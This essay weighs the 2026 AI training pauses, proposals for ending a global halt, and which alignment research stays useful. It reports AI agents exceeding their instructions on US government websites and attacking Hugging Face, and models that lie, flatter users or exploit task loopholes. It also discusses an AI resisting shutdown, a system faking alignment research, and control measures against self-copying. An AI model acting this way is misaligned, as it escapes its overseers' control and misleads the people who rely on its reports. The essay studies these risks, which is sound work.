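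OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources into safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in late September after its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company said it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* ("OpenAI stops training its newest AI models"). It resumed on 1 October, less than a week after this second pause, having disconnected the models from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* ("OpenAI has introduced Control Room, a system that stops an AI model in 35 seconds").

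On 12 September, between the two pauses, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI was now advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment.

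He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because he thought researchers could not have used the time. He wrote that studying alignment on the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the 2022 argument that extra time is more useful later, now made by the head of a leading AI company.

Amodei was careful to say that pacing doesn't mean halting. His plan has three steps:

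- AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also asked the US government to consider antitrust waivers so that companies could coordinate, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

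Discussion inside the companies went further, and included keeping future models internal and stopping the training of more advanced ones. In November Axios interviewed more than two dozen people who knew about these discussions, and Exame summarised the report in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) ("New AIs are already too powerful to release"). Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were more capable than any predecessor and harder to control. Neither company announced a decision to withhold models or stop training, and OpenAI released new models on 17 November, a week before the report.

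On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November until at least January. He called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continued and made up for part of the delay, but the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News's *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

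Six weeks is short given how fast the work is moving. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the company would have advanced nearly 1.8 times as far in a year as at the old pace.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October. The newsletter accepts that the company probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy them that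 day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, but they evidently didn't expect it to cost the company much.

### How much more likely is a halt?

These pauses did not amount to a halt, since each company stopped only part of its own work, for days or weeks, and decided for itself when to resume. There is also no sign of the cooperation Larsen imagined, in which one company warns another and both stop. OpenAI said in late November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

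The companies' leaders also say they don't want a halt. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. In the formula's terms, he thinks *u* is high and a halt might make things worse, which puts him near the bottom row of the table. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

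In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that such promises mean much, because Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. He thinks the argument about authoritarian states applies mainly to a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favor a pause that included everyone. The answer would be informative, since someone who would refuse even a universal pause is not held back by competition.

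The US government has done less than the companies have asked for. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These could help with a later halt, because states can't enforce one without some way of checking on each other. But neither limits how capable a model anyone may train, and at the end of November Amodei was still only proposing principles for a law that would. Mowshowitz also says that evaluators have so far had less access than employees, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

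How much a pessimist should raise *h* depends on how much more likely these events would be if the world were heading for a halt than if it weren't. Companies whose agents have just broken into other people's systems would probably pause whether or not a halt was coming, if only to repair the fault. Altman's support for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people, and the debate inside both companies about stopping, are stronger evidence of a coming halt.

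If the events of 2026 were twice as likely in a world heading for a halt as in one that isn't, the pessimist's *h* should rise from 5% to 9.5%, and *P* from 2.5% to 4.3%. A factor of two is probably generous, but after that update the next doubling of the odds of a halt would add 3.1 points to *P* instead of 1.8, and research that helps after a halt would be worth almost twice as much as before.

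Campaigners can take only part of the credit for any such rise. The July attack did more than any argument to bring about OpenAI's first pause. Larsen and colleagues were right, though, to single out a small evaluation project led by Beth Barnes, which later became METR. METR's investigation helped to establish what the agents had done, and Amodei cited it when he called for a slowdown. But OpenAI had announced its first pause eight days before the investigation appeared. Work of this kind may therefore help most by preparing people to interpret an accident when it happens.

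The most pessimistic also have much less to gain from a slowdown than from a halt. A slowdown mainly raises *u*, by giving people more time before superintelligence. Suppose Amodei's extra year or two doubled the odds of success if there is no halt. That would add almost 16 percentage points for someone who put *u* at 50%, but only about 0.5 for someone who put it at 0.5%. The pessimist would gain as much from raising the chance of a halt from 5% to 6.2%. Pessimists have good reason to support pacing if it leads toward enforcement, and to worry if politicians come to treat six weeks of voluntary delay as a substitute for enforcement.

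Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If Anthropic waits long enough for a rival to overtake it, pessimists will have better evidence than any from 2026 that a company can stop when stopping is expensive.

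## What must alignment research deliver before a halt can end?

A halt improves humanity's chances only if people use the time to solve alignment, and somebody then has to decide that they have solved it. A halt therefore needs an exit condition, meaning what people must know or achieve before governments lift it. Without one, governments may keep the halt forever because nobody can show that it has achieved its purpose, or they may lift it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a new president, a war or a weak economy.

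MIRI does not want a permanent halt. Malo Bourgon wrote in a footnote to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence. A halt also looks more likely to end arbitrarily than to last forever. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together, Scott Alexander cites the record of arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades and then lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A co-author of the scenario estimates a roughly 35–40% risk, with wide error bars, that an agreement on AI would dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years. If the risk stayed at 37.5% for every five years, about half of such agreements would have failed after seven years, and only 15% would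 still be working after twenty.

Pessimists who put their hopes in a halt therefore have a reason to keep some technical work going, even if they are sure it cannot succeed without one. Suppose alignment needs 20 years of research after a halt begins. On these figures, the halt lasts long enough 15% of the time. If work done beforehand cuts the 20 years to 15, that chance rises to 24%. Someone who gives a halt a 5% chance, and humanity a 0.5% chance without one, would see the overall chance of success rise from 1.2% to 1.7%. The gain is small in absolute terms but large relative to the starting chance.

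### Four proposed conditions

No government has adopted an exit condition for a halt, but researchers and campaigners have proposed several. MIRI gave a one-sentence version in January 2024. Since October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, published a full draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The scenario that Alexander wrote about is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. The group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until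 the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

| Proposal | What must be true first | Who judges | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, January 2024 | Knowledge, and justified confidence in it, have "drastically changed"; nobody malicious or careless can get hold of the systems | Not stated | Not stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable; strong public support | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure | Not stated |
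| Draft agreement, November 2025 | Possibly: an alignment field with years of solved problems, consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, controls on misuse and proliferation, and one cautious project under global monitoring | The US and Chinese governments, each with a veto | Potentially decades |
| Plan A in *AI 2040*, July 2026 | Near-certainty that AI systems at the level of the best humans are aligned; then a method that provably works for superintelligence | The two governments, then the aligned AI systems | About ten years in the scenario, or until 2100 if necessary |

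The 2024 wording sets the right standard, since "justified confidence" rules out a lucky guess, but nobody could use it to settle a dispute, because two governments could look at the same research and disagree about whether knowledge had changed drastically.

The Statement's wording is easier to apply, but also easier to satisfy too early. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who publish at the leading AI conferences. In it, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put it lower. A pessimist who signed the Statement has to hope that "consensus" will mean more than a majority of machine-learning researchers, who might accept a method that merely looked good. The Statement also requires public support, which has little to do with alignment. Voters could refuse to lift a halt long after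 researchers had solved the problem because they feared for their jobs, or demand an early end because they believed that superintelligence would cure cancer.

The draft agreement is the most detailed about who decides. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus, and either member can veto changes proposed by the technical body that runs the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the limits alone, but only for thirty days. Both governments would therefore have to agree to end the halt. This protects against haste by one of them, but it also lets a country that is behind in AI reject a good solution because it expects to lose the race that would follow.

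The draft gives much less detail on what would count as a solution. It lists conditions that the agreement "may include" but leaves the details open. MIRI describes the draft's purpose as showing that a global halt is possible, which explains the imbalance. MIRI also admits that the agreement might end badly, because world leaders could have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A government that chose to build it would be leaving the halt because it had stopped trusting the other side, regardless of the state of alignment research.

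Supporters of a more gradual approach have complained that MIRI's treaty has no real exit plan. One defender answered that the treaty creates a body to judge evidence once researchers have some, and that any more exact rule written now would be guesswork. That is a fair point about the details, but if negotiators settle no criteria beforehand, the body will settle them under political pressure, with each side already knowing which answer it wants.

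### Plan A and the cost of waiting

The scenario assumes that any agreement will decay, so the plan is to get what is needed from it quickly. The United States and China move almost all AI chips into data centres that each country can inspect, then raise the permitted level of AI together, while the existing companies go on training models. In the mid-2030s both countries stop at roughly the level of the most gifted people and set millions or billions of these systems to work on alignment and much else. Around 2040, when people are very certain that the systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over a few grave matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making policy.

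Superintelligence must wait for stronger evidence than this. In the scenario it arrives soon after the handover, but *Introducing Plan A* explains that this is for the sake of the story. Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario but speaks only for himself, would let the aligned systems take until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure.

Alexander gives three other reasons for haste besides the collapse of the agreement. First, the authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Second, chips and algorithms keep improving, until someone can train a dangerous system on equipment that a university might own. Third, a long delay leaves people exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which aligned AI might prevent.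 He concludes that the delay should last decades, not centuries.

Whether a pessimist should prefer Plan A to a halt depends on how long an agreement would last and whether AI systems can help. Suppose people need 30 years to solve alignment without more advanced AI, and Plan A gives them one attempt after ten years, with help from AI systems. Suppose also that everyone dies if the agreement fails first.

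| Risk that the agreement fails in any five years | It lasts 10 years | It lasts 30 years | Plan A is better if the AI-assisted attempt succeeds more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 39% | 6% | 15% |
| 20% | 64% | 26% | 41% |
| 10% | 81% | 53% | 66% |

Someone who gives the AI-assisted attempt a 5% chance should choose the halt in every row, including the first two, where the halt would probably collapse within the 30 years. Someone who gives it 50% should choose Plan A unless the agreement is very durable. The author who supplied the 35–40% estimate reasons similarly. He prefers Plan A, but if the risk of decline were very low, he would consider the two close, with a halt perhaps better. The scenario also discusses a halt, called Plan S. Its preferred version lasts at least three to five years, after which governments let AI advance much more slowly than under Plan A.

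The 30-year figure is a generous guess, since nobody knows whether unaided people would ever succeed. If they might need 60 years, the halt looks worse in every row.

### Telling a real solution from a plausible one

Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but they can't measure how much of the alignment problem researchers have solved. The draft agreement limits the computation used to train a model because, as Scher and colleagues explain, nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. This also makes the halt hard to end, because regulators who can't predict a system's abilities can't tell whether an alignment method will still work on it. Bourgon similarly warned in 2024 that regulators might struggle to recognise when it became safe to proceed.

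Soares argues that researchers can test methods only on systems too weak to destroy humanity, and the same limit applies to regulators. Suppose one in twenty proposed solutions is real, and reviewers always approve a real solution but also approve a false one 20% of the time. A proposal that passes one review then has a 21% chance of being real, and one that passes four independent reviews has a 97% chance. But if 5% of the false solutions break down only in systems stronger than any that reviewers may build, those will pass every review, and no number of reviews can raise the chance that an approved solution is real above about 51%.

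Repeating the tests can't solve this, so researchers have to deliver another kind of evidence along with the method, such as a proof. In Alexander's best case, AI systems help replace today's models with more mathematical ones that people can prove things about. A proof would cover stronger systems as well as weak ones, but only for the properties people thought to specify.

Alignment research could also deliver a record of correct predictions. The draft agreement's possible conditions include an alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years. Such a record would be most convincing if researchers had repeatedly and correctly predicted how a more capable model would behave, including where their method would fail. Under a halt, though, nobody trains more capable models. Researchers could practise on a series of small models, each somewhat stronger than the last, but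 they would be predicting steps that people had already taken, and the step to superintelligence would remain untested. Plan A has an advantage here because each increase in the permitted level of AI gives researchers a new prediction to check, but each increase also carries a risk.

Current alignment research falls far short of what ending a halt would require. Scher and colleagues note that people can still trick leading models into producing forbidden answers, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Fixing these faults seems a reasonable minimum for ending a halt, but Wei Dai's argument about visible problems shows the danger of treating it as enough. If regulators base their requirements only on the failures they can see, researchers will fix those failures and the halt will end with the hidden problems unsolved.

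Plan A adds a further difficulty, since AI systems would produce much of the evidence. Its safety depends on what researchers call control, which means preventing systems from doing harm even if they want to:

- The data centres have such slow outside connections that a model would need decades to copy itself out, and guards search people for storage devices.
- AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything a model does and report anything suspicious to people.
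- People and AI systems playing the part of attackers keep testing the security.
- Researchers deliberately create a few misaligned models, under extreme precautions, to see what they try.

These measures might contain a hostile system, but they do less to show that its research is honest, because a system that wanted to mislead people could write a convincing paper with a flaw they would miss. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges this, and makes it an early task to get AI systems to do good alignment research and not "try to fake it". But people need part of the solution they want from the systems to know when that task is done.

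Scher and colleagues accept that automated alignment research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. They doubt that early human-level systems could solve the problem quickly, and they argue that more capable systems would be more dangerous to use. The systems would also have to be already aligned or reliably controlled, and they think both are unlikely. These arguments are brief for such a large claim, and they are weakest against work that people can check. People can verify an AI system's mathematical proof with a simple program, whatever the system's motives, but they would have to follow the reasoning themselves to judge its theory of why a training method will still work in a stronger system.

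Somebody then has to decide whether to end the halt. One critic of *AI 2040* thinks nobody yet knows how to write regulations that separate good safety cases from bad ones. A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The critic prefers a simple rule that nobody trains a new AI until there is very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea. Officials would find this rule much easier to enforce than Plan A, which requires continual fine judgements. But it postpones the hard judgement until the end of the halt, when governments may have been waiting for decades and want to be told they can stop waiting.

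### Making people smarter first

Soares and Yudkowsky would rather change who does the research. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they believe that humanity, at its current level of ability, should not attempt to align superintelligence. Soares proposed that researchers stop trying to build general AI from scratch and work on human cognitive enhancement or whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer), so that smarter people could then work out alignment. Others at MIRI have different levels of hope for ordinary researchers.

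Bourgon argues for this route partly because he thinks it is far less risky than building AI and its success is much easier for regulators to recognise. They can test whether a person reasons better than before, or whether an emulation thinks and behaves like the person it came from, without a theory of what an alien mind might want.

Making people smarter would not remove the problem of verification, because regulators would still have to decide whether to believe the solution those people presented. They might find it even harder to follow than one from ordinary researchers. But they would have better reasons to trust the people presenting it than to trust an AI, because those people would have families and reputations and would die with everyone else if they were wrong. Emulations would deserve a little less of this trust. Someone could make thousands of copies of an emulation and run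 them at high speed, which would raise some of the same questions about power and control as AI does.

Time is a more serious obstacle. Nobody can emulate a human brain today, and AE Studio gave up on brain-computer interfaces because they looked too slow. People enhanced as embryos could not do research for at least two decades. If enhancement and the research that followed took 25 years in total, an agreement with a 37.5% chance of failing in each five-year period would have less than a 10% chance of lasting long enough. For an even chance, the five-year risk would have to be below 13%.

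A reader of the 2024 update doubted that humanity needs the detour. Citing Einstein, Newton and Darwin, the reader thought that people of ordinary ability might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, because conceptual progress is often invisible until it suddenly arrives. These cases show that sudden progress is possible, but people remember them because they succeeded, and it is hard to name the problems on which equally gifted people got nowhere. They also fit Soares and Yudkowsky's view rather well, since all three men were among the most exceptional scientists in history.

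A supporter of Plan A was very sympathetic to pausing until people had such enhancements, and saw enhancement as the fallback if AI systems proved unable to help safely. Pessimists and moderates could therefore both back enhancement research now. It could be useful even without a halt, although it would then almost certainly come too late.

### Can alignment research advance during a halt?

In 2023 Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the open-source group EleutherAI, argued that a pause would probably backfire. She wrote that alignment researchers need feedback from real systems. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general AI to experiment on, and their theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments produced little. In her view, a halt would take away the feedback that made the field productive. Amodei relied on the same idea when he compared the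 models of 2023 to bacteria.

If Belrose is right, *s*, the chance that people solve alignment after a halt, may be hardly higher than without one. But unlike researchers in 2019, researchers after a halt today would have every model that companies had already built, including systems vastly more capable than GPT-3 whose workings nobody understands, and the draft agreement would let people keep using them. The earlier period is also poor evidence about what a well-funded field could do with decades, because very few people were working on the problem then.

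Pessimists can add that experiments on stronger systems matter less than Belrose thinks, since the results may not carry over to superintelligence. This argument weakens her objection to a halt, but it also weakens the hope that experiments during a halt will achieve anything, so research would have to rely mostly on theory.

In June 2026, Anthropic seemed to assume that alignment research could advance during a pause in frontier AI development. In a blog post quoted by MIRI, the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of pausing so that society and alignment research could "keep up". Amodei later called pausing undesirable, as the previous section described.

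How much researchers could do would depend on the rules. The draft agreement sets its limits by the number of basic arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Operations in the run | New model | Further training of a model from before the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval needed; approved techniques only | Approval needed; approved techniques only |
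| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval needed; approved techniques only | Banned |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Training DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of the time, took about three times the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations.

Many kinds of alignment research would fit within these limits. Theorists need hardly any computing power. Interpretability researchers can study models that are already trained, and testers can probe them for deception. The small examples of dangerous behaviour that Christiano wants researchers to build would often need fewer than 10²² operations.

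Research on new ways of training models would suffer most. Anyone planning a run above 10²² would have to hand over all the code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, which would not yet include a new alignment technique. Researchers could try the technique on small models, but to test it on large ones they would have to persuade the technical body to add it to the list or grant an exception. The draft names safety evaluations among the activities that might get an exception, but either government could block an exception.

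The draft would also restrict research, whatever the size of the experiment, if it advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call this unfortunate but necessary. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given ability by about two-thirds each year. After five more years at that pace, a model trained with the permitted 10²⁴ operations would match one that needs about 240 times as many today. A single invention can speed this up. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years of normal progress by itself.

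Alignment work that also advances capabilities would be hard to classify under a halt. An inspector could reasonably have classed RLHF as either safety work or a capabilities advance. Verifying the halt would rely partly on interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to advance AI. Many alignment researchers have those skills, so they would presumably be interviewed too.

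The paper was written in 2025, when a halt could still aim to come before any AI was able to automate AI research. It warned that if such a system already existed, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as what they trained. By September 2026 Amodei was saying that AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, an agreement signed now might have to limit the use of existing models too, and alignment researchers would then lose some of their best tools.

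One supporter of Plan A says a major drawback of MIRI's treaty is that it would substantially slow alignment work on current techniques. A pessimist who thinks such work is nearly worthless may not mind, but one who is unsure which research will matter has good reason to want the treaty to protect this work, with its own computing budget and list of approved experiments. These protections should be written in before anyone signs, because each exemption added later would need the consent of two governments that suspect each other of cheating.

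## Which research done now would still be useful years later?

Research done before a halt in AI development shortens the time the halt has to last. So a pessimist who expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone can align it may still want to do research that others could finish, either during a halt or if AI progress slows on its own. Those successors might also be AI systems that take over from human researchers. Some kinds of work would still be useful to them after ten years, while others would be obsolete after two.

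### Work that more people cannot speed up

The main reason to start some research early is that adding people can't speed it up. Nate Soares made this argument in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), replying to researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by the alignment progress they make along the way. Suppose, he wrote, that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If general AI is 26 years away, a project that completes all 900 person-years but brings AI forward by two years leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces.

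By the same numbers, if people work on all four slow pieces for five years before a halt, the halt can be five years shorter. Five person-years of the other work, done before the halt, would shorten it by about ten days for a field of 180 people.

Soares thinks the slow parts of alignment research are those that need a theory of minds, or the right concepts for thinking about them. Many people can study a system's behaviour in parallel, but new concepts take longer. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often builds on slightly wrong ideas until a younger generation learns them well enough to see what is wrong. If alignment needs three such rounds, a few rushed years at the end will not be enough. He called even 25 years optimistic.

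One reader objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, while engineering goes much faster when more people join, as in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Once somebody has a framework, many engineers can help apply it. A third thought a less rigorous approach might be enough, if methods that work on today's systems let those systems help with the next ones. Christiano also appears to reject the idea that safety research is harder to divide up than other AI research, according to a reply in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*.

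Soares's numbers are invented, so they can't settle this. His argument is strongest for someone who already believes that alignment needs new concepts, as most near-certain pessimists do. Even they may not know in advance which questions are the slow ones. One of his readers pointed out that people may learn this only from experiments, which large teams do well.

### Agent foundations

MIRI's old programme, agent foundations, studies what makes something an agent, meaning a system whose actions make sense as attempts to reach a goal. Researchers want to know which systems will turn out to be agents, how they will behave, and which designs can survive their builders' mistakes.

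Shutdown is a good example. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In 2015 Soares and colleagues listed conditions for a "corrigible" agent, one that lets people correct it. For instance, it must shut down willingly when somebody presses its shutdown button, and must not stop anyone from pressing the button. They left open what an agent would have to value to meet all the conditions.

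*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of values and proves that an agent with those values would meet five such conditions, even if it saw only part of its surroundings, planned many steps ahead and made copies of itself. The paper also proves that if an attacker has tampered with an agent, no general procedure can decide in every case whether the agent is still safe. Auditors can get an answer only if they limit how many steps ahead they look.

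This is roughly how foundational work is supposed to become useful. One group posed a question, and somebody answered it ten years later, when AI systems looked very different. But the proof describes an agent that already has the right values, and nobody knows how to train a neural network to have them reliably. A reader of Soares's note asked how to turn such abstract guidelines into something a trained system would follow, which is still an open problem.

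### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's agenda, which Gretta Duleba joined in 2026, starts from the claim that different minds in the same world tend to form the same concepts. Some everyday evidence supports this. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have worked out most of what it could refer to. Researchers have also found human-like concepts inside neural networks, and can join parts of separately trained networks.

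Gas in a box shows why this might happen. The molecules collide so often that any uncertainty about their positions and speeds soon grows until the details are useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box still help to predict the gas, so a person, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on them.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell call a quantity like this a natural latent. It has to meet two conditions. Take two distant chunks of the gas:

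- Either chunk alone is enough to work out the temperature.
- Once someone knows the temperature, studying one chunk tells them nothing more about the other.

They then proved a theorem about translating between minds. Suppose two minds make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has internal concepts that account for everything the parts have in common. The first mind can be sure its concept is recoverable from the second mind's concepts, whatever those are, only if the concept is a natural latent. Part of the proof uses an extreme case, in which the second mind's concept is a complete description of one part of the world. The first mind's concept must then be recoverable from that part alone and, by the same reasoning, from the other part alone. This is the first condition in the list.

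If human concepts such as "person" or "harm" were natural latents, researchers could expect to find them in some form inside a very alien AI. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell say they would then learn enough about abstraction to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, look among them for a good thing to aim at, and redirect the AI's planning toward it.

By 2026 Wentworth and Lorell had worked out part of the mathematics, but most of their plan was unfinished. The theorem tolerates small errors in the two conditions, but it assumes that both minds make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that slight differences between the predictions can break the match, and offers a partial repair that it describes as mediocre. The theory also covers what information a concept must carry, but not how a mind stores it or what laws connect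 one concept to another. Wentworth and Lorell describe the question of how neural networks represent the structure of the world as wide open. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) they wanted to move from theory to practice by building a product and learning from its users. A year later they were mainly looking for the next theoretical step.

This kind of work can be slow. They offered a bounty for a proof of one of their conjectures, spent most of four months on it themselves, and announced success in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One step turned out to be invalid, and they couldn't repair it. A new proof came a year later. More staff might have found it sooner, but the bounty had already invited outsiders to try.

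Readers of the 2025 update raised deeper doubts. One thought that concepts like love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind need not share them. This objection fits the mathematics well, since the clearest examples of natural latents are physical quantities such as temperature. The same reader compared Wentworth and Lorell to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory.

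Another reader thought the last step, redirecting the AI's planning, made little sense. The reader imagined editing a person's brain so that they would spend 50 years alone on an island working on one problem in number theory. The person would eventually wonder why they were doing it, and an edit that removed the ability to wonder would probably ruin their mathematics too. A defender answered that people can plan decently for goals they don't hold, which suggests that planning is somewhat separate from wanting. The critic agreed that this might work for ten minutes but doubted that it would last. The defender's point gives some reason to hope that planning can be redirected, but an AI would have to keep pursuing human values for much longer than ten minutes.

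### How different kinds of work age

| Kind of work | What keeps it useful | What makes it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | It doesn't depend on any one model design | Its definitions turn out not to fit real systems |
| Methods tied to one model design | Companies keep using the design | Companies switch to a new design |
| Datasets and benchmarks | Current models still fail the tests | Models improve until the tests are too easy |
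| Software tools | Researchers keep using and repairing them | AI systems can write better ones in a day |
| Trained people | They can move to new problems | They leave the field, or AI systems overtake them |

How well a project ages also depends on how much engineering it takes. AI tools keep cutting the time needed to write research code, so a large engineering project may take much less work if researchers wait. One safety researcher proposed assuming that coding time halves every year. Before starting anything big, researchers would then have to explain why they should do it now and not in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering. The idea comes from space travel, where a probe launched toward another star in 2025 might arrive after a faster one launched in 2040.

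Suppose a project would take 40 weeks of engineering now or 10 weeks in two years, and nobody will use the result before then. Waiting gives more value per week of work if the result has more than a 25% chance of still mattering in two years. Most pessimists would probably put that chance higher, judging by forecasts like Soares's. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably arrive within a year should not wait, though they should ask whether anyone would have time to use the result.

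The same researcher reviewed the papers they had worked on in 2024 and concluded that half were badly timed. One described a competition in which teams attacked and defended language models. The competition depended heavily on models that were already out of date, and it would have cost far less to run in 2026. Another paper, which showed that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, was well timed because other researchers soon built on it.

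Some other work also has to happen right away, including finding security holes before attackers do, work that other people are waiting for, and research meant to influence a current political argument. This last exception matters most to pessimists who want a halt, because a convincing demonstration of a dangerous model is much more useful before governments decide than after.

Preparing people takes longer than preparing software. *My research agenda in agent foundations* compares the stage reached by its author, who began working independently in 2022, to the start of a doctorate. Someone who wants experienced theorists to be available at the start of a halt has to train them beforehand, even if none produces an important result by then. Paying a few theorists through uncertain years costs much less than training a frontier model, and they can move to another agenda if theirs fails.

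### AI systems as the later users

Anyone choosing a research project for its value in five years now has to consider that an AI might use the results. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the company cares about this because AI models already help develop their successors, and alignment could fall behind unless they speed it up too.

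A larger test followed in August, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour and checked the score. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

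For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of AI safety experience had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

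The comparison was unfair to the people, who never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading companies might do better with more time and stronger incentives. The cost difference is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

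In a like-for-like comparison from another part of the study, thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that chose their own direction. Human guidance therefore seems to add little for faults that a benchmark can measure. Older human research still seemed to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in one trial on flattery, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was a single run, so this is only suggestive. But the agents relied heavily on what people had published, and 98% of their methods for the flattery problem followed one established approach.

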